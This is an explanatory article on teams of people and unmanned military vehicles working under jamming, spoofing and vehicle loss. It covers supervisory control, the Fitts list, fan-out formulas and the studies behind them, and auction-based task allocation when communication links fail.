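# Human-machine teams of unmanned vehicles in contested settings

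## What a human-machine team of unmanned vehicles is

A human-machine team consists of people and machines that depend on each other to complete a shared task, each able to do its own part. Armed forces want teams in which the machines are unmanned vehicles. These are aircraft, ground robots or vessels with no one aboard, steered by software or by a person at a distance. The aim is for one person, or a few, to direct many vehicles at once, even in a contested setting, where an opponent tries to disrupt, deceive, take over or destroy the team.

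Suppose a supply convoy has to pass along a valley road, and a sergeant in a parked truck sends six small drones ahead to search it. The sergeant is the operator, the person who directs or supervises the vehicles. The sergeant picks "search road" from a menu, draws a line on a map and sets a minimum height, rather than flying each drone. A prepared group behaviour that an operator can call up and adjust in this way is called a play. Software on the drones splits the road into six stretches and keeps the aircraft apart. Twelve minutes in, the enemy starts jamming, which means drowning out radio or satellite navigation signals so that nobody can use them, and two drones beyond a bend disappear from the sergeant's map. A third sends back a picture of farm trailers parked across the road with wet blankets hung over them. Its recognition software labels the trailers "truck", with low confidence.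 They could be a roadblock, a decoy or a shelter that a family put up last night, and nobody has written a rule for this case.

The team relies on the drones to see past the bend and on the sergeant to make sense of the trailers. While the sergeant studies the blankets, nobody is watching the other vehicles, and the two drones that are out of contact follow whatever instructions they were given for a broken link.

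### Remote control, supervision and teaming

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle over a radio link, and the vehicle does little without that person. Under supervisory control, software steers while the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* traces the term to Roethlisberger and Dickson, who applied it in 1934 to human workers in a production team. Supervision makes larger groups possible. The number of vehicles one operator can handle effectively at once, called the fan-out, depends heavily on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without the operator's attention.

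Teaming requires more than supervision. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions that separate a teammate from a tool. The machine has to pursue the same goal as the people, change the state of the problem and coordinate its actions with theirs. A person and a machine that search separate halves of a zone without communicating are not a team. By this definition, jamming can break up a team without damaging any vehicle. The two drones behind the bend still have the goal and are still searching, but coordination has stopped.

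Other definitions require different levels of autonomy. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), compares ten related terms. It rates the machine's autonomy in "human-machine teaming" as low to medium and reserves "high" for "human-autonomy teaming". *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, calls for far more autonomy, saying that a machine teammate should form its own estimate of the situation and decide its own course of action. Two armies that both announce "teaming" may therefore be buying quite different systems.

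The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word "teammate" because he thinks it misleads users about what a machine can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertool", which he says make it plainer that the machine serves human goals. The National Academies committee considered this objection but kept the metaphor, noting that soldiers have long worked with animals and that calling a person and a machine a team does not give them equal authority or responsibility. This answers the concern about status, but the concern about misplaced confidence is harder to answer in a contested setting, where an operator may keep trusting a "teammate" after the enemy has compromised it.

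Military writers also classify systems by the person's role in the loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before a given action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody is in a position to stop it. The labels apply to each action separately, so one drone can dodge a tree with the sergeant out of the loop, search a road with the sergeant on the loop, and hold fire until the sergeant approves.

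All of this assumes a working link. If jamming cuts the link, a system designed to have a human on the loop runs with the human out of the loop, even though nobody chose that. A system that needs human approval waits for a message that cannot arrive. Even with a good link, describing a person as in or on the loop does not establish whether they can do anything useful. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation and some ability to predict what the system will do. An operator with two seconds to veto a manoeuvre is on the loop but does not meet all of these conditions.

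The six drones are also a swarm, because they share information and divide the task among themselves. A hundred drones flying preloaded routes may make a large raid or a light show, but they are not a swarm. If one drops out, its part of the job goes undone, whereas nearby drones in a swarm can detect the loss and take over. Sharing information also means that a false report from one vehicle can reach all the others. Wojton and colleagues expect integration problems, including limited bandwidth and unplanned group behaviour, to compound as swarms grow.

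### The argument from two premises

The usual case for such teams rests on two claims:

1. People cannot process all the data that the vehicles produce (the data premise).
2. Machines cannot respond creatively to situations that nobody foresaw (the novelty premise).

The argument for teaming people with machines is that each makes up for what the other lacks. Nurkin and Siegel (2023) make a similar case in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, pairing the processing power of AI with the social intelligence and judgment of people. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Its example is the first-person-view drone in Ukraine, which a pilot guides through the drone's own camera. The pilot provides reasoning and guidance, while the drone is fast and expendable.

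Both premises go back at least to 1951, when ten American psychologists under the editorship of Paul Fitts advised the US government on air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, described a person doing demanding mental work as "essentially a one-channel computer", able to attend effectively to one problem at a time. The only way round this, they thought, was to add more people. Of machines they wrote that a designer fixes their flexibility in advance, so that a machine tries as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for and no more. They put their comparison into a list of eleven entries, which concerned the machines of the day:

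| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deduction, including calculation |
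| Induction, or drawing general rules from cases | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the Fitts list, or some variant of it, was still the most widely used technique for dividing work between people and machines, according to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

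The problem with the list is that it treats a job as a set of tasks that a designer can freely divide up. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is hard because manual skill fades without use, so the operator is out of practice when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs time to understand the current situation. People who ran industrial plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but the sergeant has no such time when taking over a drone above the trailers. Watching the machine is hard too. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated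 person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

The argument from two premises therefore needs a third, that a person who supervises many machines can still supply the creativity when it is needed. Advocates of the argument seldom state this premise. Bainbridge's evidence came from process plants and flight decks, where no enemy was at work. An opponent can choose when that creativity is needed, which makes it harder to supply.

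Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, went further and rejected the lists. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation transforms the work, rather than just taking over a human's tasks and leaving the rest unchanged, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask how to make people and machines get along together.

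The objection applies more to how designers used Fitts's list than to the 1951 report that contained it. As de Winter and Dodou show, Fitts's group had already warned in that report that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their skill, and that a controller cannot take over intelligently without having followed the traffic beforehand. The group set out four degrees of human control, from fully automatic operation to people making most of the critical decisions with better displays. One of the four was automatic control with a human monitor, much like today's human on the loop, and they judged it one of the worst arrangements for keeping a person alert. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. De Winter and Dodou also complain that the critics' talk of partnership gives engineers no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function, and that such theories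 are hard to disprove.

Some roboticists give a more usable answer by starting from interdependence. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) ask designers to identify where each party relies on the other and to support that reliance. A dependency is hard if the joint activity cannot proceed without the other party's help, and soft if that help would only improve it. Supporting one dependency can create another. A blind person relies on a guide dog to navigate, and the dog then relies on the person to decide where to go. Similarly, when a team adds a drone to see past a bend, somebody has to tell the drone what to look for and judge what it sends back.

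Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this. Each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary. The first and third, observability and directability, appeared earlier in Christoffersen and Woods (2002), *How to make automated systems team players*. Under the interdependence view, designers still have to decide who does what, but that decision alone does not complete the design.

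The novelty premise remains, and it needs to be tested. Fitts's group hedged it in 1951, writing that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. By 1962 Fitts was calling the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it as well or better, so a machine's failure shows only that the psychology is incomplete. On that reasoning, the premise describes what people do not yet understand at a given date. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou already named machine learning as a form of induction and cited computers that beat people at recognising faces under certain circumstances, and software has advanced a long way since.

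There are still specific reasons to doubt how well machines can perform against an enemy. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* says that most existing AI comes from methods designed for a single decision-maker, which treat everything the machine did not cause as chance. A drone built that way would treat an enemy's change of position as a random event and fail to counter it. However, this is a fault in one way of building software, and the article proposes another.

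The premise about people needs testing too. Fitts and colleagues noted that people vary notoriously under extreme stress, with some breaking down completely and others performing creditably. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) regards human variability as an indispensable asset, without which few of the field's usual remedies would work. Both can be right, and an army that relies on the sergeant's imagination will get breakdowns as well as good performances. A fair test would give people and software the same unforeseen situation and the same time to respond. Trials in which people review plans that software proposes come closer to this than most. If machines did well, the argument from the two premises would fail, but the case for teams might not, because *No AI Is an Island* argues that the more intelligent a machine is, the more skill it needs in working with people.

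### What an opponent does to the team

Hostile pressure comes in four kinds: lost links, false signals, compromised vehicles and physical loss.

When the link to a vehicle fails, the operator can neither observe the vehicle nor direct it. The operator can still predict what it will do, but only if they know in advance how it behaves without a link. Links between vehicles matter as much. Jamming can split a swarm into groups that have different information about the valley, so that two groups search the same stretch of road and neither searches the next. Game theorists call the loss from choosing separately, compared with full cooperation, the price of anarchy. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* recommends giving team members goals that keep this loss small even when they cannot talk to each other.

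Spoofing means feeding a vehicle false signals so that it misjudges, for example, where it is. The attacker relies on the error going unnoticed. A spoofed drone may fly smoothly and report on time while it places the trailers on the wrong side of the river. Bainbridge described a similar danger that doesn't involve an enemy, in which automatic control hides a fault by correcting for it until the trend is past recovery. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

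A compromised vehicle is one that an opponent controls or feeds false data, though the team may still trust it. Spoofing is one way to compromise a vehicle. The harm spreads through the same information sharing that makes a swarm useful. For example, if one vehicle falsely reports that a stretch of road is clear, its neighbours search elsewhere. If the operator discovers the deception, they may also distrust the uncompromised vehicles, and the team then loses those reports too.

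Physical loss is sometimes part of the plan. Nurkin and Siegel describe sending in cheap vehicles to saturate enemy defences and make the enemy use up munitions, though they caution that even vehicles built for such losses can cost several million dollars with their payloads. After a loss, the remaining vehicles have more ground to cover, and if the lost drone was relaying messages, links are cut too. A destroyed drone and a jammed one can look the same to the operator at first because both go silent, but they require different responses.

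### How to tell a good team from a lucky one

If a convoy gets through, the sergeant may have judged the situation correctly, or the enemy may have already left. Wojton and colleagues argue that mission outcomes alone cannot show where a team is vulnerable, because either the people or the machines can perform poorly in a mission that succeeds. They imagine a drone that finds survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot that pulls them out and a medic who treats them. A count of people saved would not show how the drone chose where to search, or whether the team reached the worst injured first. So they want evaluators to examine the team's capabilities and how its members interact, as well as what it achieved.

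Workload, the demand a task places on a person's attention, senses, speech and movement, is the most familiar of the other measures. A team can succeed while its operator is working at full capacity, but it then has no spare capacity to deal with a broken link. Automation does not always reduce workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance got worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

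Situation awareness means knowing where the vehicles are, what they are doing and what is likely to happen next. Researchers can measure it in a simulator by freezing the action, blanking the screens and questioning the operators. It depends heavily on transparency, which is how far an interface shows what the software is set to do, why, and with what confidence. The low confidence shown beside the label "truck" is a small example of transparency, and the sergeant would have treated the trailers differently without it.

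An operator's trust in a machine should match how reliable the machine is at the time, which can change within a minute in a contested setting. Too much trust contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and too little leaves the operator redoing work that the software had done properly.

Recovery after failure is how quickly and fully the team returns to acceptable performance after something breaks. Wojton and colleagues list robustness among their measures of team performance, and they also look at whether members step in for each other and shift work between them. Evaluators have to break something on purpose to measure recovery, because it can't be observed in a demonstration where nothing fails.

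No accepted formula combines these measures. The National Academies committee found that researchers on human-AI teams had not yet quantified the relative importance of team characteristics and processes. If one design lowers workload and another recovers faster from a lost link, someone has to judge which matters more for the mission.

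## The mathematics of how many vehicles one person can supervise

A simple formula gives fan-out from neglect time and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to bring a neglected vehicle back up to standard. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University worked on the formula for ground robots in the early 2000s. Researchers who later applied it to aircraft treat the result as an upper limit.

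### Neglect time and interaction time

Suppose each of the sergeant's drones can search for 90 seconds before it needs help, and each spell of help takes 30 seconds. Once the sergeant has dealt with one drone, there are 90 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough to deal with three more. The sergeant can therefore manage four. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula with a picture of this kind, in which three interaction times fit into one neglect time and the "plus one" stands for the original robot:

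fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, get the same result by calculating fan-out as one divided by the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. A drone that needs 30 seconds of help in every 120 takes up a quarter of the sergeant's time, so four drones take up all of it.

An operator working at full fan-out is therefore busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the sergeant busy 75% of the time, so the safe number by that standard is two.

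The "plus one" also depends on what a vehicle does while the operator attends to it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate fan-out by dividing activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, by interaction time. If the sergeant's drones keep searching during the 30 seconds of help, each is active for 120 seconds and the fan-out is four. If they hover during that time, each is active for only 90 seconds and the fan-out is three.

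Neglect time depends on both the operator's standard and the surroundings. A drone falls below a high standard sooner than a low one. To show the effect of surroundings, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock. The denser the obstacles, the sooner it stops. They also point out that designers can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down. A high fan-out therefore doesn't prove that a team is good, since it may only reflect slow robots that take longer to reach trouble.

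Fan-out also depends on how much the operator trusts the robots. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This method consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, or set short, easy goals because they doubted the robot could solve small problems by itself. If an enemy gives the sergeant reason to doubt the drones, fan-out falls even for the drones that are working normally.

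For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test. A team is feasible only if each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose the sergeant wants to add a ground robot that can go only 60 seconds without help and then needs 40 seconds of attention. This works with two drones, because they need 30 seconds each and the robot can wait 60. It fails with three, because they need 90 seconds in total. The sergeant could manage four drones alone, but a team that includes the ground robot is limited to three vehicles.

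### Waiting for attention

The basic formula has every vehicle getting help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and General Electric, objected that people solve complex problems one at a time, much as Fitts's group had said in 1951. When two vehicles need help together, one of them waits. A vehicle also waits when the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the bottom of the fraction:

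fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Operators also need time to regain awareness of a vehicle's situation after turning to it. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time, so they do not count it again as waiting time.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet valley, no waiting | 90 s | 30 s | 0 s | 4 |
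| Each interaction starts 15 seconds late | 90 s | 30 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Jamming also cuts neglect time | 30 s | 30 s | 15 s | 1.67 |

In the last row, the sergeant can keep one drone up to standard but doesn't have enough time left for a second. The other drones may still be in the air, searching badly or circling. An opponent can shrink the team in this way without destroying a vehicle. Jamming could also lengthen interaction time, since the sergeant needs longer to understand what a drone is doing from a broken picture, and this would further reduce the number of drones the sergeant can supervise.

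The corrected formula also has a weakness, because it treats waiting time as a fixed input even though waiting time depends on the size of the team. An operator with one drone, for example, has no queue of vehicles to attend to. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula only as a more cautious upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

Twelve people took part in the test, nine of whom had some experience as pilots. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences, in two 30-minute sessions with either seven or thirteen events that forced a change of plan. Three people used each of the four versions of the display. The simplest was a table of times. Another showed the same information as a coloured timeline, and a third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. In the most automated version, the software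 armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed, which accounted for an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue. For example, operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier sessions into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by up to 67%, depending on the display. Even with the most automated display, whose software did the routine work, it fell by 36%.

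The display with warnings and suggestions did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in improving the later schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The researchers also took inactivity as a sign that a person had not noticed a problem, but someone thinking about what to do next would look the same in the records.

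### How effort grows with numbers

Fan-out assumes that every vehicle needs its own share of attention. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, treat this as one of three cases, using computer scientists' notation for how the work in a calculation grows with the size of the problem.

If the operator draws a search area on a map and the vehicles divide it up themselves, the operator's effort is the same for six vehicles as for sixty. Sycara and Lewis write this as O(1). If the operator sets a route for each vehicle, the effort is proportional to the number of vehicles, or O(n). It grows faster than that number, written O(>n), when the operator has to coordinate vehicles that depend on one another. Their example is two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, and the operator has to correct it with the other robot and then return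 to the first. A military example is an attack in which several aircraft must arrive together. If every pair of vehicles had to be coordinated, six vehicles would make 15 pairs and twelve would make 66.

A play like the sergeant's moves some, but not all, of the work from the second case to the first. Suppose that calling up and adjusting "search road" takes the sergeant 60 seconds in every ten minutes, however many drones take part, and that each drone also has one problem in that time that needs 30 seconds of personal attention. Six drones then keep the sergeant busy for 240 seconds out of 600, or 40% of the time. Without the play, six drones that each needed 30 seconds of help in every 120 would require 150% of the sergeant's time. If jamming doubles the number of problems per drone, the play still takes 60 seconds, but the problems take 360 instead of 180. The sergeant is then busy 70%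 of the time, the level beyond which performance had dropped in the earlier studies.

Recent software makes the group command very easy to give. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types a sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire, and a language model writes the code that sends out the drones. A separate software agent for each drone checks possible incidents, and the operator receives locations and pictures. The developers tested it with one to five drones, which is too few to show how many false alarms or failures a large group would send back to the operator. *UAV-SwarmAgent* also examines the pictures, which the play leaves to the sergeant, but in a contested setting this saves work only if the software can recognise decoys.

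Group commands have another drawback. Sycara and Lewis note that designers fix most of a swarm's behaviour beforehand, so an operator can change little of it during a mission. They report an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. In open ground, the people did worse than a simple program written for the task. The people's contribution grew as obstacles and walls made the environment more complex, and those who could select groups of robots and give them new instructions did better than the program. This gives some support to the novelty premise, although the program was simple and the people faced no enemy.

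With enough automation, one person can nominally supervise very large groups. In American field trials, one person supervised 100 robots, according to *GURU* (2026), but the operator's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

### Pilots with one, three and five aircraft

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, NASA researchers Monk, Rorie and colleagues compared team sizes by having active-duty drone pilots fly one, three and five simulated aircraft in separate 40-minute runs, in traffic modelled on a busy day in Californian airspace. The abstract lists sixteen pilots, but the description of the participants lists fifteen, which fits the statistics. The pilots sent aircraft to orbit targets for four or five minutes, timing each orbit with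 an on-screen stopwatch. They also had to steer away from other traffic when a warning system sounded an alert, and each run included six planned conflicts.

| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Missions completed per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
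| Time spent orbiting beyond what the mission required | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |

The pilots kept their aircraft apart almost as well with five as with one. Only one of the three failures came from a slow response. In the other two, pilots avoided the traffic but then turned back to their route too soon. Going from one aircraft to three added more than six completed missions, but going from three to five added just over three. The pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

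The alerts explain the difference between the two results. A sound alerted the pilots to approaching traffic, but nothing alerted them when an orbit had lasted long enough or when the traffic had passed and they could return to course. They remembered when they had one aircraft, but when they had five, an aircraft circled for more than three and a half minutes after it should have left. This agrees with Cummings and Mitchell's finding that most waiting comes from problems nobody has noticed.

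It also affects how far the safety result applies in war. A drone that loses its link can trigger an alert, but a spoofed drone that keeps flying smoothly may not, so the sergeant would have to notice the error without help. The pilots' performance with the stopwatch is a better guide to that situation than their success at avoiding traffic.

### Fleets of up to fifteen drones

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, compared the formula's prediction with people's performance. They built a headset display that shows drones moving over a three-dimensional miniature of a site, and calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from activity and interaction times in their simulator. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in seven-minute runs. The researchers paused each run three times to ask the pilots what was happening. At two of the pauses, at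 least one drone had lost accurate satellite positioning.

The pilots' awareness of the drones' condition scored 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen, so most of the loss came before the limit that the formula predicted. Their awareness of the whole mission's progress fell less, from 0.76 to 0.70. Their self-rated workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. With large fleets, they stopped trying to improve routes and mostly reacted to alerts. One pilot said that five drones would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and fifteen would be manageable only in a simulator.

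Each drone covered about 40 inspection points in a fleet of five, 38 in a fleet of ten and 32 in a fleet of fifteen. Xu and colleagues link the drop to the pilots' change of strategy. It may also reflect what Olsen and Wood call task saturation, when there is too little work for the vehicles available. Fifteen drones covering 32 points each would have inspected about 480 of the site's 532 points, so some drones may have had little left to do towards the end.

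These averages are rough because they come from only six pilots. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper limit and regard five to ten as the practical range. They write that delays, poor video and position errors would lengthen interaction time and shorten activity time in the real world. Their task was also a routine inspection rather than a military one. A battlefield would have all of these problems, and an enemy would try to make them worse.

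Team size also changes during a mission, as drones fail or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) had 34 people watch seven-second clips of drones flying in a flock. The flock size varied between clips, from 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload.

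After a small reduction, people tended to report a higher workload than when the flock had been that size all along, and after a small increase, the same or a lower one. If this holds in the field, a sergeant who loses drones one at a time will not feel the full relief of having fewer to watch. With changes of eight or more, the effect on workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change resets the operator's mind, though they had predicted that large changes would move workload further from normal. Spotting a missing dot is also a small part of supervising drones, and software can usually do it.

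### When several vehicles need help at once

The formulas use averages, so they can show a manageable workload even when the sergeant can't keep up at the busiest moments. Four drones fill the sergeant's time exactly if they need help one after another, but if all four need it at once, the last one waits 90 seconds. With six drones, the last one waits two and a half minutes.

If each of six drones needed help a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all six would need it together about a millionth of the time. But a jammer that covers the valley can affect all six at once. Crandall and colleagues restrict their formula to robots that perform independently of one another, and an attack on shared radio links or satellite signals breaks that condition.

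In the NASA simulation, the effect appeared with only two simultaneous conflicts. The pilot took about 15 seconds to respond when the only conflict involved an aircraft he or she was not viewing, and about 30 seconds when the aircraft on the main display had a conflict at the same time. Sometimes the pilot did not notice the second conflict until the alert became more urgent. These delays occurred even with a working warning system and clear instructions on how to avoid the danger.

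Software can help by putting the requests in order. Sycara and Lewis compare the operator to a clerk serving a queue, and they tested different ordering rules with people supervising simulated search-and-rescue robots. Showing only the request that had waited longest gave worse results than showing the whole list. Putting the quickest repair first did better on several measures, and in theory this rule gets the most robots moving again in a given time. Lewis reports elsewhere that performance was still poorer than predicted when the system chose which robot people should attend to. The quickest-first rule also has a drawback under attack, because it leaves the longest repair until last, and the drone that needs it may be the one that has found the roadblock.

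However, Sycara and Lewis point to data showing that performance per robot declines smoothly as teams grow, rather than dropping suddenly at a limit, because people lower their standards when they are busy and raise them when they have time. A sergeant with six jammed drones would probably let four of them do a poor job rather than lose control of all six, though whether that is acceptable depends on the mission.

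### Too little to do

Better software lengthens neglect time, which always raises the fan-out in the formula. If each drone needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, the fan-out is 121, and a sergeant with six drones is busy for three minutes an hour. Cummings and Mitchell warn that operators can lose awareness through boredom and complacency as well as overload, and the basic formula does not account for this.

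A Predator crew member's shift could last up to 12 hours, most of it spent watching and waiting, MIT News reported. In a long simulated mission with little to do, operators paid less attention with each hour, according to *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles*. Those who paid more attention generally performed better, and the best either concentrated very hard or switched between activities to stay engaged. The operators did better in some ways and worse in others than people with a moderate workload in an earlier study, so a quiet shift does not always lead to poor performance. Giving operators more to do was not a simple solution either, because busier operators were better at finding and destroying targets but interfered with the software tracking those targets.

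An army could give the sergeant more drones to fill the quiet hours, but the sergeant would then have far too many when jamming started. It could instead add operators. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of several operators supervising robots together suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity, which leaves them time to help when several robots need it. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) compared pairs of operators who had 12 robots each with pairs who shared 24. Path-planning software improved performance in the experiment, but there were signs that it weakened the operators' awareness of the situation. A second operator would share the sergeant's queue, but both could still miss a drone that was going wrong without an alert.

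## Models of coordination when links fail or vehicles are compromised

The sergeant can supervise six drones with little effort only while the drones divide the road among themselves. Software can arrange this in two ways. A central dispatcher, one program on the truck or a drone, can collect all the reports and send out all the assignments. Or the drones can settle the division by exchanging messages, without a dispatcher.

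### A dispatcher or an agreement

A dispatcher needs a two-way link to every vehicle, direct or relayed. With those links, it can compare plans for the whole team and pick the best one. One team in the US swarm exercises used a dispatcher. The drawback, as Lott and Honary (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, is that communication, computing and authority are all in one place. The dispatcher can reassign a drone's stretch of road if jamming cuts that drone off, but if a shell hits the dispatcher, the drones keep their last assignments and nothing can change them. An enemy who takes over the dispatcher controls the whole team.

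Drones that divide tasks among themselves must all stay connected, directly or through one another, long enough to exchange several rounds of messages. No single loss has to stop them, but each drone works from its own copy of the team's information, and the copies diverge when messages go missing. The sergeant may find this harder to notice than a failed dispatcher, because all the drones on the map look busy.

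### An auction with three drones and three tasks

Many distributed systems divide work by auction. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls a cornerstone of the field. Each vehicle bids for tasks according to how well it could do them, and the highest bid wins. There is no auctioneer, so every vehicle keeps its own record of the highest bid so far for each task and which vehicle made it.

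Suppose three drones have to inspect a bridge, a farm and a bend in the road. Each drone can take up to two tasks, and the table shows how it scores them. A drone's second task is worth two points less because the drone gets there later.

| | Bridge | Farm | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone B | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Drone C | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Each drone first fills its own list of tasks, called a bundle, starting with the one it scores highest. Drone A bids 9 for the bridge and 5 for the farm. Drone B bids 8 for the bridge and 4 for the bend. Drone C bids 6 for the farm and 3 for the bend.

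The drones then exchange bids and record the highest for each task. A has won the bridge, C has won the farm and B has the highest bid for the bend. However, a drone that loses a task also drops every task it added afterwards, because those bids assumed that it would do the lost task first. B has lost the bridge, so it drops the bend too.

B now builds a new bundle with the bend as its first task, so its bid for the bend rises from 4 to 6, which neither A nor C can beat. After one more exchange, the three records match and the auction ends. A takes the bridge, B the bend and C the farm, for a total of 21 points, the highest possible.

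Choi and colleagues proved that the auction ends with no task assigned to more than one vehicle, and that the total score is at least half of the best possible. The proof assumes that bids can reach every vehicle, if necessary through others, and that the tasks a vehicle already has never make another task more valuable to it. Two neighbouring buildings can break the second assumption, since a drone on its way to one can reach the other with little extra travel. The drones don't need identical maps, because only the records of winning bids have to match.

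Even when the conditions hold, the auction can miss the best plan. Suppose there are only two drones and two tasks. The first drone scores the bridge 9 and the farm 8, and the second scores the bridge 8 and the farm 1. With the same two-point deduction, the first drone wins both tasks for a total of 15. Sending the first drone to the farm and the second to the bridge would have totaled 16.

### Cutting the network in two

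Suppose jamming separates drone A from B and C before the auction starts. A receives no other bids, so it keeps the bridge and the farm. B and C hold their own auction, where B wins the bridge and the bend and C wins the farm. The bridge and the farm each get two visits, but both auctions end properly and the drones have no sign of a problem.

If the link is cut after the auction, a task may not get done at all. B and C have a record that A won the bridge with a bid of 9. If the enemy then shoots A down, neither can beat that bid, so the bridge goes unvisited. A designer can make old claims expire after, say, two minutes without contact. But if A is only out of contact and still flying to the bridge, a second drone will go there as well. The software cannot distinguish these cases from silence alone, so a longer expiry time reduces duplicate visits but leaves tasks undone for longer when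 a drone has been lost.

Lott and Honary measured how often lost messages spoil a plan. They gave four simulated robots ten targets on a grid and compared several methods of dividing up the targets, with 100 attempts for each method. A plan counted as complete if every target appeared in exactly one robot's route, and as stable if it stayed the same over three checks in a row and then for ten more rounds of messages. The table shows the results with perfect links and with half of all messages lost at random.

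| Method | Complete, perfect links | Stable, perfect links | Complete, half lost | Stable, half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle auction (a version without synchronised rounds) | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Robots claim tasks by their effect on route length | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Robots evolve and exchange plans for the whole team | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Robots predict each other's plans, then settle conflicts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
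| Each robot calculates the same plan from shared data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

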